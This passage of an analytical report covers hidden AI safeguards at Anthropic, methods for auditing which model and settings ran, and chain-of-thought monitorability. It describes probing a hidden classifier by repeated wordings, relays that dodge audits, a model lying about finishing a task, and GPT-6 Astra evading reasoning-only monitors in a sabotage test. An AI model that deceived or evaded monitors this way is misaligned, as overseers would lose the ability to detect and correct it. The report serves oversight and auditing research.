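and the attacker can tell which, because no notice appeared. Without notices, the attacker has 50 fluent answers and doesn't know which ones are sound. The post by thezvi describes the notice as an oracle for evading the classifier. It also quotes a user, probably joking, who said that Fable 5 helped with interpretability research as long as they never used the word "improve".

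Attackers can test the answers themselves, which weakens the argument for keeping the safeguard secret. A rival laboratory could send one problem many times in each of two wordings, one that might trigger the safeguard and one that almost certainly wouldn't, then run the code. If the safeguard cut the success rate from 80% to 60%, about 80 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect it. A well-funded laboratory can afford that, but a doctoral student whose program has failed twice can't. Secrecy would therefore work best against the people with the fewest resources, who are also the least likely to be building a frontier model.

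Anthropic's best reply is that hiding a safeguard still slows determined attackers down, although it can't stop them. An attacker needs only one request to test a wording when the system shows a notice, but dozens when the safeguard is hidden. An account that sends the same problem 160 times is also easier to spot.

Although robust safeguards take time, Anthropic could have used the visible fallback for this subject from the first day, with a broad classifier, as it did for biology. It could also have released the model later. Interconnects estimates from the original Mythos announcement that the model had been ready for more than two months, but acknowledges that this measure is imperfect. After people protested, Anthropic announced a visible version in less than two days.

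The speed of that change doesn't refute the premise, because Anthropic achieved it by accepting more false positives. The cybersecurity safeguards, which were visible from the start, show how long it can take to reduce false positives. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced fewer of them than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The company was right that a robust safeguard takes time to develop, but wrong to treat a hidden one as an acceptable way to avoid the wait.

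The claim about false positives matters most to ordinary users, and they had no way to check it. Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on June 10, and the question triggered a visible downgrade. By the next day, the same question got a normal answer. People who see an error like this can report it, and Anthropic now asks them to do so through a command in Claude Code, a button in its apps or an appeal form for API requests. People wrongly affected by an invisible safeguard don't know they have anything to report.

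Anthropic could look for such errors itself by having staff review a sample of flagged requests and count the mistakes. According to The Decoder, it stores Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days so that its safety classifiers can work. Such a review would be a reasonable way to improve the classifier, but outsiders would have to trust the result, and reviewers may not be able to tell from a request alone whether someone was building a rival model or studying how models train.

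A false positive also does more harm when it is hidden. After a visible fallback, a user with an innocent request has an answer from Opus 4.8 and knows to check it or try elsewhere. After covert weakening, the same user may build on a bad answer. Worry adds a further cost, because people who were never affected may start doubting good answers. A rough total is

cost = r · h + s · d

where r is the share of requests wrongly flagged, h the harm from each, s the share of requests that leave users suspicious, and d the harm from each suspicion. Anthropic's argument concentrates on keeping r small. The thezvi post concentrates on s. It argues that a safeguard affecting 0.03% of requests does more damage than a visible one affecting 0.3%, if users worry about 3% of their requests as a result. Those last two figures are illustrations, but the reaction in June suggests that s was much larger than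 r. Many people on X insisted that the true rate must exceed 0.03%, and nobody outside Anthropic could show otherwise.

The strongest defence, which thezvi also raises, is that users already face invisible limits. Every AI company trains its models to avoid certain content, and the models don't announce each time that training has shaped a reply. But those limits apply to everyone who uses the model, so outside researchers can study them by sending test questions. A runtime rule can depend on the account as well as the request, and the provider can change it overnight. Researchers who tested the model with harmless questions would therefore learn nothing about what a chip designer received the next day.

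Hiding safeguards is most justified when the possible harm is grave and attackers can't easily tell whether an answer is right. Instructions for a dangerous pathogen might qualify, since testing them is slow and hazardous. But Anthropic used visible fallback for biology and hidden safeguards only for software and chip design, where an expert can often test an answer within hours.

### Whether a system card is enough

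Anthropic disclosed the policy in the system card on release day, including which subjects the limits covered, what methods the company might use and how much traffic it expected to affect. Critics found the passage within hours, and the company changed course the next day. If Anthropic had said nothing, it might have kept the policy for months. Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind, which leaves open whether any company has used them without announcing it.

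That is a good argument for publishing such rules, but it doesn't show that publication is enough. Users could learn from the card that the setting existed and, in part, what triggered it, but not whether it was on for a particular request. A researcher who had read all 319 pages still couldn't have told a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Reading the card might even have made things worse, by giving the researcher a reason to distrust every disappointing answer about training a model.

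Many users would never have seen the passage, which was in a 319-page technical document. In the launch post, Anthropic told users that they would get a notice whenever a fallback occurred. That promise was accurate for the subjects listed in the post, but someone who had read only the post could have assumed that no notice meant no intervention. People who used Fable 5 through another company's product had even less reason to look up Anthropic's card.

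One could argue that the people affected had no right to a notice, because developing a competing model with Claude already broke the terms of service. This argument has some force for users who knowingly broke the terms, but none for users the classifier flagged by mistake. Even for deliberate violators, a refusal would enforce the terms just as well without misleading anyone. The provider can't tell the two groups apart with certainty, so it can't withhold notices from deliberate violators without also withholding them from users flagged by mistake.

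A general document, such as a system card or the "system spec" that Forethought proposes, can let the public judge a policy, but a user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs a notice attached to that answer. As a compromise, Anthropic could tell organisations each week which of their requests it had limited. Attackers would learn which wordings worked much more slowly than with immediate notices, and honest users could redo the affected work. Some users would already have acted on the bad answers, so a delayed notice would suit research better than, for example, code that goes straight into a running service.

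The June reversal applied only to later requests. In announcing it, Anthropic did not offer to tell earlier users of Fable 5 whether it had weakened any of their answers. The company rewrote the passage in the card on June 11. The card's changelog records that an earlier version described different safeguards, but readers have to find the original wording in articles and blog posts that quoted it.

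## Auditability: checking from outside what was run

Auditability is the ability to establish later which model and settings produced an answer. In the notation used earlier, an auditor has the request x and the output y, and wants to recover the weights θ and the configuration c.

Suppose a bank uses a model to help assess a loan in March, and the applicant complains in June. The provider's record could show which weights ran, what hidden prompt they received and what effort level reached the model. The bank usually can't see that record and has to trust the provider. The bank's own record shows only what its software requested and what the response reported. The bank can also send the same request many times in June and compare the answers with the one from March. This output test needs no cooperation from the provider, but it examines the service in June, so any conclusion about March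 is an inference.

A user's record can lack a number that an auditor needs. *HireWatch* (2026), a test of how models comply with US employment law, tried to confirm that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned more at a higher thinking setting. It found no count of reasoning tokens in Anthropic's usage data, although Anthropic documents such a field, so it measured the length of the returned thinking text instead. That length grew from 908 to 2,954 characters at the higher setting, but the text may be only a summary of the reasoning.

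*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes joining the two records. The user signs an authorisation, the provider signs receipts for its calls, and an auditor matches them one to one. *AEX* (2026) also attests requests and responses, but does not try to establish which model ran. A signature shows who issued a receipt and that nobody has altered it since, but a provider can sign a false statement.

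### Testing the outputs

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed an output test for relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. It uses the fact that models have favourites when someone asks them to pick a number, letter or colour at random. The test has four steps:

1. Collect reference answers. The auditor asks the official service five such questions 1,000 times each and stores the answers.
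2. Collect suspect answers. The auditor asks the relay the same questions 50 times each, or 250 requests in all.
3. Compare the two distributions, one question at a time.
4. Combine the five results and apply a false-alarm rate chosen in advance, here 5%.

The comparison uses the chi-squared statistic, summed over every possible answer from both services:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

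Suppose one question offers the letters A, B and C. The official service picks them 600, 300 and 100 times, and the relay picks them 20, 20 and 10 times. If both services had the same preferences, the relay's expected counts, based on the pooled answers, would be about 29.5, 15.2 and 5.2. This gives a χ² of 9.3 and a p-value of about 0.9%, which is the probability that two services with identical preferences would differ by at least that much.

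Five questions give five chances of a low p-value by luck. Miao and colleagues allow for this by combining them:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

If the other four questions each have a p-value of 0.5, the combined value is 0.047, about five times the smallest of the five. That is just under 5%, so the auditor would conclude that the services differ. Repeating the test raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests an honest relay every week for a year at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one.

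Miao and colleagues tested every case in which one of 16 models was claimed and another was used instead, 240 in all. The average p-value never exceeded 0.5%, even when both models came from the same family. An audit cost less than five cents for each of the four models whose costs they estimated. A dishonest relay could still pass by recognising the audit questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

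### When a changed setting looks like a different model

Miao and colleagues also kept the right model and changed its configuration in 26 ways. They tried all 26 on GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash, and 13 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, with 100 audits for each combination. Minor changes included a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature. Moderate ones included requiring lower-case answers, and large ones included a persona or an order to prefer the last option. The table shows how often the test wrongly suggested a different model:

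| Model | Minor changes | Moderate changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Up to 31% | Varied widely | 100% for most, 0% for some |
| GPT-6-Sol | Often, for some changes | – | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 | Often, for some changes | Varied widely | 94–100% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Often, for some changes | 99–100% | 100% for most, 0% for some |

A relay can fail the test when it has only added a system prompt, so a failure doesn't prove that the model was swapped. This sensitivity helps auditors look for hidden settings, although the test can't identify which setting changed. None of the 26 changes altered reasoning effort, and the researchers kept thinking off or at its lowest level throughout, so it remains unclear how well these questions would reveal a hidden cut in effort.

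### Resellers that may run another model

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models in places where the developers don't offer it, without documenting where requests go. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models through three of the services, counting each model at each service as one endpoint, for a total of 24.

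A tool called LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to chosen questions, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to the wrong model. It named the right model for three more, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the tool's errors on six endpoints they built with known models. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At the 3% rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The real false-alarm rate could be higher if the resellers add their own prompts, but probably not by enough to explain all 11 mismatches.

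A second test compares the distributions of whole answers. It missed 18.67% of the known substitutions, so passing it is weak evidence that a reseller is honest.

Changed settings could explain some of the results. At two services, requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which thinks before it answers, produced replies like those of DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't. A reseller could cause this by swapping the model or by turning thinking off. Parikh met the same ambiguity with Kimi K2.5. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% at Google to about 37% at all three resellers, yet LLMmap identified the correct model each time. The data don't show the cause, but checking only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

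### Comparing a service with its own past

Outsiders have no trusted copy of an official service to compare it with, so they compare its current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent services the letter "x" every hour and requested one token of output and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over 24 requests and compared neighbouring periods. In laboratory tests, the method could detect one extra training step. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

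Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter return. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it may miss a change that affects only the length of answers.

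Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the output text. They look for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied. If the model's scores for the tokens are z₁ and z₂ and the temperature is T, the odds between them are

exp((z₁ − z₂)/T)

Suppose an update raises one of two tied scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities move from 50–50 to about 50.2–49.8, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, they move to 73–27. To find prompts that produce such ties, the researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. Users can't apply this method where the provider fixes the temperature, as Anthropic does during Claude's extended thinking.

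*AgentProv* (2026) looks for hidden text, like the block Parikh detected on Grok, by comparing the number of prompt tokens a provider reports with the number the model's public template should produce. The study found nine endpoints with a surplus of the same size on every prompt. The method requires the model's template and tokenizer.

### Auditing hidden reasoning

Users also pay for reasoning tokens that they can't count. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) reports that more than 90% of the tokens users pay for are often hidden from them.

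*CoIn* (2025) relies on a trusted third-party auditor. The provider commits to data about each hidden token using a hash tree, a structure that exposes later changes, and the auditor checks the token count and whether the hidden text is relevant to the task. *CoIn* detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *IMMACULATE* (2026) argues that a provider could still pass by padding the reasoning with relevant text from a cheaper model.

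*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes an audit that doesn't need the provider's cooperation. It predicts the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer. A large gap between the predicted and reported counts across many requests would be suspicious, but on a single request the model may have reasoned for longer than usual.

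### Proving which computation ran

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can repeat the computation. *DiFR* (2025) does this for open-weight models, and within 300 output tokens it can almost always detect a service that has compressed the weights to 4-bit numbers to save money. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same model, input and random seed can give different outputs on different processors, so auditors accept small numerical differences instead of requiring an exact match. For closed models, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) moves the repeated computation into protected hardware, so the client can check it without seeing the weights.

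Cryptographic proofs replace the trusted copy with a mathematical check. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design in which the provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Anyone could then check on an ordinary computer that a response, including its hidden reasoning, is consistent with that commitment. The proof would not reveal what a hidden prompt says. A provider could commit to a prompt that weakens certain answers, and the proofs would still pass.

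A provider could also try to construct its evidence afterwards. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) warns that a proof of a replay in a standardised version of the model does not show that the original run took place. *FlashProve-Next* aims to make constructing evidence afterwards take at least as much work as running the model honestly. If it succeeds, cheating would save the provider no work, though the provider may still have other reasons to cheat.

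Protected hardware can also issue a signed statement of what it loaded. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server computes a digest, a short code that changes if the weights change, and includes it in the statement. Users can then confirm that an auditor tested the same weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon rent out suitable hardware but don't offer such statements through their model APIs. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic document no equivalent. It estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years.

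| Method | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers | Text from the suspect service and a trusted one | Whether the two behave alike |
| Track token probabilities | An API that returns them | Whether the service has changed |
| Track tied tokens | Text at a temperature near zero | Whether the service has changed |
| Audit committed reasoning tokens | The provider's cooperation and a trusted auditor | Whether the token count is inflated |
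| Predict reasoning length | Prompts, answers and bills | Whether the count is plausible |
| Repeat the computation | The weights, or protected hardware that holds them | Whether the output fits the stated model and settings |
| Cryptographic proof | The provider's cooperation | Whether the output fits a committed configuration |
| Hardware attestation | A service built on protected hardware | Which code and weights were loaded |

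### How many trials a user needs

Users of closed models are mostly limited to output tests, and small losses of quality take many trials to detect. Suppose a model's accuracy on coding tasks falls from 80% to 77%, similar in size to the 3% drop that Anthropic found when it investigated Claude Code. The number of trials needed before and after the change is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

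The 1.96 sets a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% power). With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, n is about 2,900 per group. Sun and colleagues measured a cost of $0.27 to $1.24 per task for GPT-5.6-Sol, so running both groups would cost roughly $1,600 to $7,300.

A change in reasoning length can be much easier to detect. If the average moves by d standard deviations, then

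n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For half a standard deviation, n is about 63 per group. A developer could collect that many transcripts in an afternoon.

Both figures assume that the trials are independent, the groups are equal in size, and the developer planned a single comparison in advance. Someone who notices a bad week and then tests that same week will get more false alarms. The second formula also assumes that lengths vary about as much after the change as before. A few very long traces can dominate the average, so it may help to compare logarithms of the lengths.

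Repeated runs of one task are not fully independent. If each task runs m times and the correlation between its results is ρ, the required number of trials grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the number of trials needed rises from 2,900 to almost 11,000. Using the same tasks before and after the change avoids much of this increase, because each task is compared with itself.

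The less demanding test can show from sixty-three transcripts that Claude now reasons less, but the developer still has to score the answers to show that they got worse. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) notes that longer reasoning is not always better. For example, a model also reasons less when it no longer checks a correct answer a third time.

### How audits expire

An accurate audit can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models decided whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The experiment ran in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. On the main pitch, every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run.

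The size and pattern of the bias were less stable. Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later. Facchini had requested a dated version, which should stay fixed. Yet GPT-4.1's bonus for elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its bonus for French names from 0.30 to zero. Across all nine effects Facchini measured, chance would produce differences this large about 0.5% of the time.

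The evidence for any single effect is weaker, because the 5,400 calls in each run share only 36 founder names. Treating the calls as independent gives a p-value of 0.029 for the smaller elite bonus, but allowing for the shared names raises it to 0.585. The original audit's record is also incomplete, because the software didn't save the name of the model that answered in 2025.

Providers acknowledge that such changes happen. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini compared what companies promise about retiring models with what they did:

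| Company | Stated notice for generally available models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service; only the removal date is documented |
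| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 still available |

None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or a notice period before the model changes. The companies make those promises in documentation that they can edit. A single author classified the documents with help from a language model, but published the list so others can check it.

New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year, longer than any notice period in the table. Facchini recommends repeating audits when the model changes instead of on a fixed schedule, and having every response identify the version that produced it. A dated redirect could trigger a new audit, but auditors would still need to test outputs regularly because an unannounced infrastructure change could not trigger one.

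### Scoring Claude Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 answered

Benchmark results also depend on knowing which model answered. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how evaluators handled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when its classifiers passed flagged tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 or refused them. If f is the share of flagged tasks, a is Fable 5's accuracy on the rest, and b is Opus 4.8's accuracy on the flagged ones, there are three possible scores:

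- Fable 5 on the tasks it answered: a
- Both models together: (1 − f)a + fb
- Flagged tasks counted as failures: (1 − f)a

| Evaluator | Counting rule | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Both models together | 64.9, first place |
| Vals AI, graduate-level science questions | Both models together | 93.18%, second place |
| Vals AI, graduate-level science questions | Refusals count as failures | 55.56%, 94th place |
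| Agents' Last Exam | Only tasks that Fable 5 handled alone | 22.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Both models together | 22.0% |
| ARC Prize | Declined to run its verified tests, because Anthropic would store the private questions | None |

The two Vals AI science scores differ by 37.6 percentage points, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share of the questions. The choice of rule changed the score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22 points. A reader who saw only the overall index would not know that Fable 5 was nearly unusable for some kinds of science.

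Someone choosing a product needs the combined score, because customers get both models. A researcher studying Fable 5's abilities needs the score *a*, though it leaves out a selected group of tasks, mostly scientific ones. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 led under both rules. But GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, and *VerifierBench* (2026) cautions that comparisons across harnesses describe whole configurations, not the models alone.

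Evaluators could separate the scores only because Anthropic's software recorded each switch. Claude Code logged the switches as separate events rather than showing them in the answers, so evaluators had to search the logs. Under Anthropic's original plan to weaken some answers covertly, there would have been no switch to find. The June scores also soon became outdated, because Anthropic replaced the safety filter on July 1.

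### What a reproducible record contains

Developers can't control the provider's record, but they can improve their own by stating settings in the code. Setting the reasoning effort takes one line, and Chenail-Larcher and colleagues treat leaving it unset as a defect in itself, because the default can change and developers may believe a system reasons deeply when it reasons very little or not at all.

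In Facchini's 2026 runs, the software logged the requested model and the model named in each response, and kept the exact prompts from both years. The study also reports the reasoning settings. Effort was set to none for GPT-5.6-Sol and low for Fable 5.1. Thinking was off for DeepSeek and left at the default for Gemini, where it can't be turned off.

*JudgeArena* (2026), a tool for evaluations in which one model judges another, saves the final value of every main setting, including defaults, because a later version may have different ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds the scoring rules, since a changed scorer can give a different result for the same output. A record that would let someone repeat a run and check its score contains the following:

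| Part of the record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Identity | Date and time, provider, any reseller, model requested, model named in the response |
| Software | Versions of the harness and libraries, feature flags if known |
| Input | Complete system prompt, messages and tool descriptions |
| Settings | An explicitly set effort level, thinking mode, token limits, temperature, and any change during the conversation |
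| Substitutions | Dropped or replaced parameters, fallbacks, refusals and retries |
| Output | The raw response, the reason it stopped, and all token counts, including reasoning |
| Scoring | The scorer and its version, excluded cases, and the rule for refusals and fallbacks |

A recorded setting can still be a poor choice. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend higher effort for safety-critical work, but their corrected code sets effort to `minimal` for a question about a safety-critical system. Because the level is written in the code, a reviewer can question the mismatch.

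## Oversight: who is told about settings and who controls them

Oversight is the power to notice what a system does, question it and correct it. Records help only with noticing and questioning. A bank's log showing that a model assessed loans at low effort protects applicants only if someone reads it, knows why low effort matters, and has the authority to raise the setting or stop the system.

Monitoring can be a setting that someone has to switch on. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its monitoring of the agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the system wasn't running at the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now monitors all internal work in which Astra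 models use tools, and the monitor alerts staff who can stop a job.

### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| User | Product or model name, effort menu, any notices | Their own effort level and choice of product |
| Operator | Its own requests, token counts, summaries of reasoning where offered | Prompts, requested settings, limits on its own users |
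| Outside evaluator | Public outputs, and raw reasoning if the provider agrees | Nothing directly, but it can publish its findings |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | It can order corrections or impose fines within its legal powers |
| Provider staff | Hidden prompts, raw reasoning, flags and routing rules, depending on their job | Any of these, depending on their job |

Operators have little power over providers beyond the right to leave. Facchini found that OpenAI's terms let customers end the contract if the company materially reduces functionality. Fixed model names help less than operators might expect. Of the providers Facchini examined, only Anthropic unconditionally promises that a fixed version will stay the same, and its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

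Outside evaluators can sometimes see more than paying customers can, on terms the provider accepts. In a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developers shared internal models and the models' raw reasoning. Google DeepMind says it may grant access to raw reasoning if the access is proportionate to a specific purpose. Davies and Bearman, who collected these examples, note that developers still choose whether to disclose information about monitoring, and that these disclosures rely largely on the developers' own tests.

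Provider staff can see and change the most settings, but an engineer who changes a default may not know what depends on it, such as the company's ability to monitor the model.

### Effort and the monitoring of reasoning

A safety monitor can read another model's reasoning for signs of deception or cheating. If someone lowers that model's effort setting, the monitor may have less reasoning to read.

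In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of how well a monitor can predict specific facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The full paper, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores most of these tests as

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. If a model cheats in 2% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 98% accurate, but it scores zero on this measure.

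Some of the tests check whether a monitor can tell what influenced an answer. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. In the paper's worked example, the model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must therefore account for at least

(85% − 25%) / 85% ≈ 71%

of the hinted answers. To get full marks for detection, the monitor has to flag at least that share.

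Monitorability generally rose as the models reasoned for longer. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the models' actions and answers. Monitorability was generally low when the reasoning was short, and Guan and colleagues doubt that future systems could be used reliably and safely under those conditions. They point out that whoever deploys a model currently chooses its reasoning effort, and so can make the model easier to monitor by raising it.

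The company can also switch to a smaller model at higher effort. In OpenAI's experiments, the smaller model was about as capable as a larger model at low effort and much easier to monitor, but it needed more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model only once and measured ability mainly on maths, science and coding, so the amount of extra computation may differ in other training runs or on other tasks.

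A monitor can recover some of the missing information by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint. This helped most at low effort. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it, so an operator without access to reasoning would gain less from asking.

Having a model reason more doesn't reveal misbehaviour that requires no thought. In one set of tests, the model's tools failed and it could simply lie about having finished the task. Its reasoning showed no sign of some of those lies.

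Later studies complicate the link between length and monitorability. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) applied eight methods of shortening or lengthening reasoning to one small model, Qwen3-4B. Longer output correlated with better monitorability and with more resistance to misleading cues (0.73 for resistance). Eight methods on one model are too few to estimate these correlations reliably.

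*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to reason more briefly. The training mostly preserved monitorability, which in one example was unchanged after the reasoning shrank by about 70%. Where monitorability fell, the loss depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length. The result may not apply when an operator simply lowers a model's effort setting, because these models became brief through training.

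Lowering the effort setting may also do little. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that on arithmetic, both models tested wrote about the same amount at every effort level. An operator therefore can't assume that a lower effort level has made monitoring worse, or that a higher one has improved it, without first checking reasoning length.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that the same effort level can give a monitor less information after a model upgrade. Astra was harder to monitor from its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at medium effort, mainly because its reasoning was shorter and more often empty. The gap largely closed on several tests when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but it remained on two others. In one of those two, outside information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning explained them as if it had reached them independently.

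Astra is also better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like, which could help it hide its intentions. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer reasoning is harder for a model to control. In a sabotage test where OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning, particularly at lower effort. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions, so a company that lowers effort has more reason to monitor actions as well as reasoning.

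### What summaries and empty blocks withhold

Operators often can't run the monitors described above, because they receive only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a study of subtle influences on models, used a monitor that received the full reasoning of four models but only summaries for three Claude 4.5 models, because Anthropic's API returns only summaries. An operator's monitor would have the same limit, and the operator couldn't tell if a summary left out the one sentence that mattered. Guan and colleagues excluded Claude 4 and recent Gemini models from their comparison because those models' APIs share only summaries.

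When the thinking block is empty, an operator's monitor can see only the answer and any actions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured what this can hide by giving open-weight models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer did not. For gpt-oss-120b, the figure was above 90%. In 11.8% of the influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint, so full access to the reasoning would not have fully solved the problem.

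Anthropic's token counts partly make up for an empty block. A bank could notice that the model now uses half as many tokens on each loan application and ask its supplier why, but it couldn't tell from the count whether the model had considered an applicant's nationality.

Davies and Bearman propose, as a compromise, that developers give raw reasoning only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments. This would limit the risk of rivals copying the model and let outsiders check the provider's claims. The bank would still depend on those outsiders to look for the problem it cares about.

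### Forethought's argument for system specs

Forethought starts from the documents in which companies describe how they want their models to behave, such as Claude's constitution. These documents set targets for training, and the public can use them to decide how far to trust a model.

A runtime change can contradict such a document even if its text stays the same. Under the constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Answers weakened under Anthropic's original Fable 5 policy would have met neither requirement. Anthropic could reply that the constitution governs Claude's conduct and not what the company does to Claude on its servers, but Forethought wants to close that gap.

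The argument also depends on outsiders being unable to detect such changes. A rule could apply to one political party's members or to a single person, and an auditor who tests the service from a new account would never trigger it. This premise is strong for narrow rules but weaker for changes that affect everyone, because output tests and token counts can often reveal them.

Forethought worries that once a company can quietly alter answers for selected people, a government could press it to do so, as governments have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain speech.

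Companies already apply some rules to particular users. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This differs from covert weakening because OpenAI disclosed it and users can see a refusal. But a refused user may not realise that someone else would have received an answer.

Forethought bases two recommendations on these premises. A company could publish a "system spec" describing how the whole deployed system behaves, or declare that its existing spec applies equally to any deployment. It could also pledge not to use undisclosed, conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers. Employees who discovered a violation would then have good reason to report it.

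The pledge needs a standard for how prominent a disclosure must be, and Forethought includes one. Without such a standard, the Fable 5 policy would have complied, because Anthropic had described it in the system card.

Even with that standard, the pledge would not have covered Anthropic's reduction of Claude Code's default effort in March 2026, because a default that drops for everyone isn't conditional. The pledge would arguably cover an experiment on randomly chosen users. A system spec could cover both kinds of change if it listed the defaults and the company updated it before changing them.

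### Objections to disclosure

Some safeguards work less well when people know how to trigger them, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for making a safeguard invisible. A system spec can avoid much of this problem by naming the restricted subjects and the possible consequences without publishing the classifier's rules. It is harder to attach notices to individual answers without weakening security.

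A provider that must disclose every change to an effort label could also comply while keeping the label "high" and reducing the work the model does at that level. Sun and colleagues therefore want providers to specify what each level controls, including the token budget, how long an agent works and how it behaves. They also want reasoning charges to be verifiable.

Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold a rule than its result. A routing formula or a long system prompt may be valuable to a competitor, but telling a hospital that its request ran at medium effort reveals very little.

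People would ignore notices if they received too many. Suppose a company always has 50 experiments running, each on 2% of its users, and replaces them every two weeks. The average user is then in one experiment at a time and would receive 26 notices a year, mostly about trivial changes.

Limiting notices to important changes would help, but someone has to decide what is important. Anthropic and many of its users disagreed about the lower default of March 2026. A numerical threshold would leave less to the company's judgement. For example, a provider might have to announce any change that moves average reasoning length by more than 20%. That rule alone could miss a harmful line in the system prompt, so it would also need a threshold for answer quality.

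Outsiders can't verify a pledge, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Forethought accepts that pledges offer rather weak protection and expects third-party verification to replace them. Until then, a pledge gives employees a specific promise to point to if the company breaks it. Public pressure also has limits. OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was harder to monitor drew considerable scrutiny, but the company still released the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputation alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

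### What current rules require

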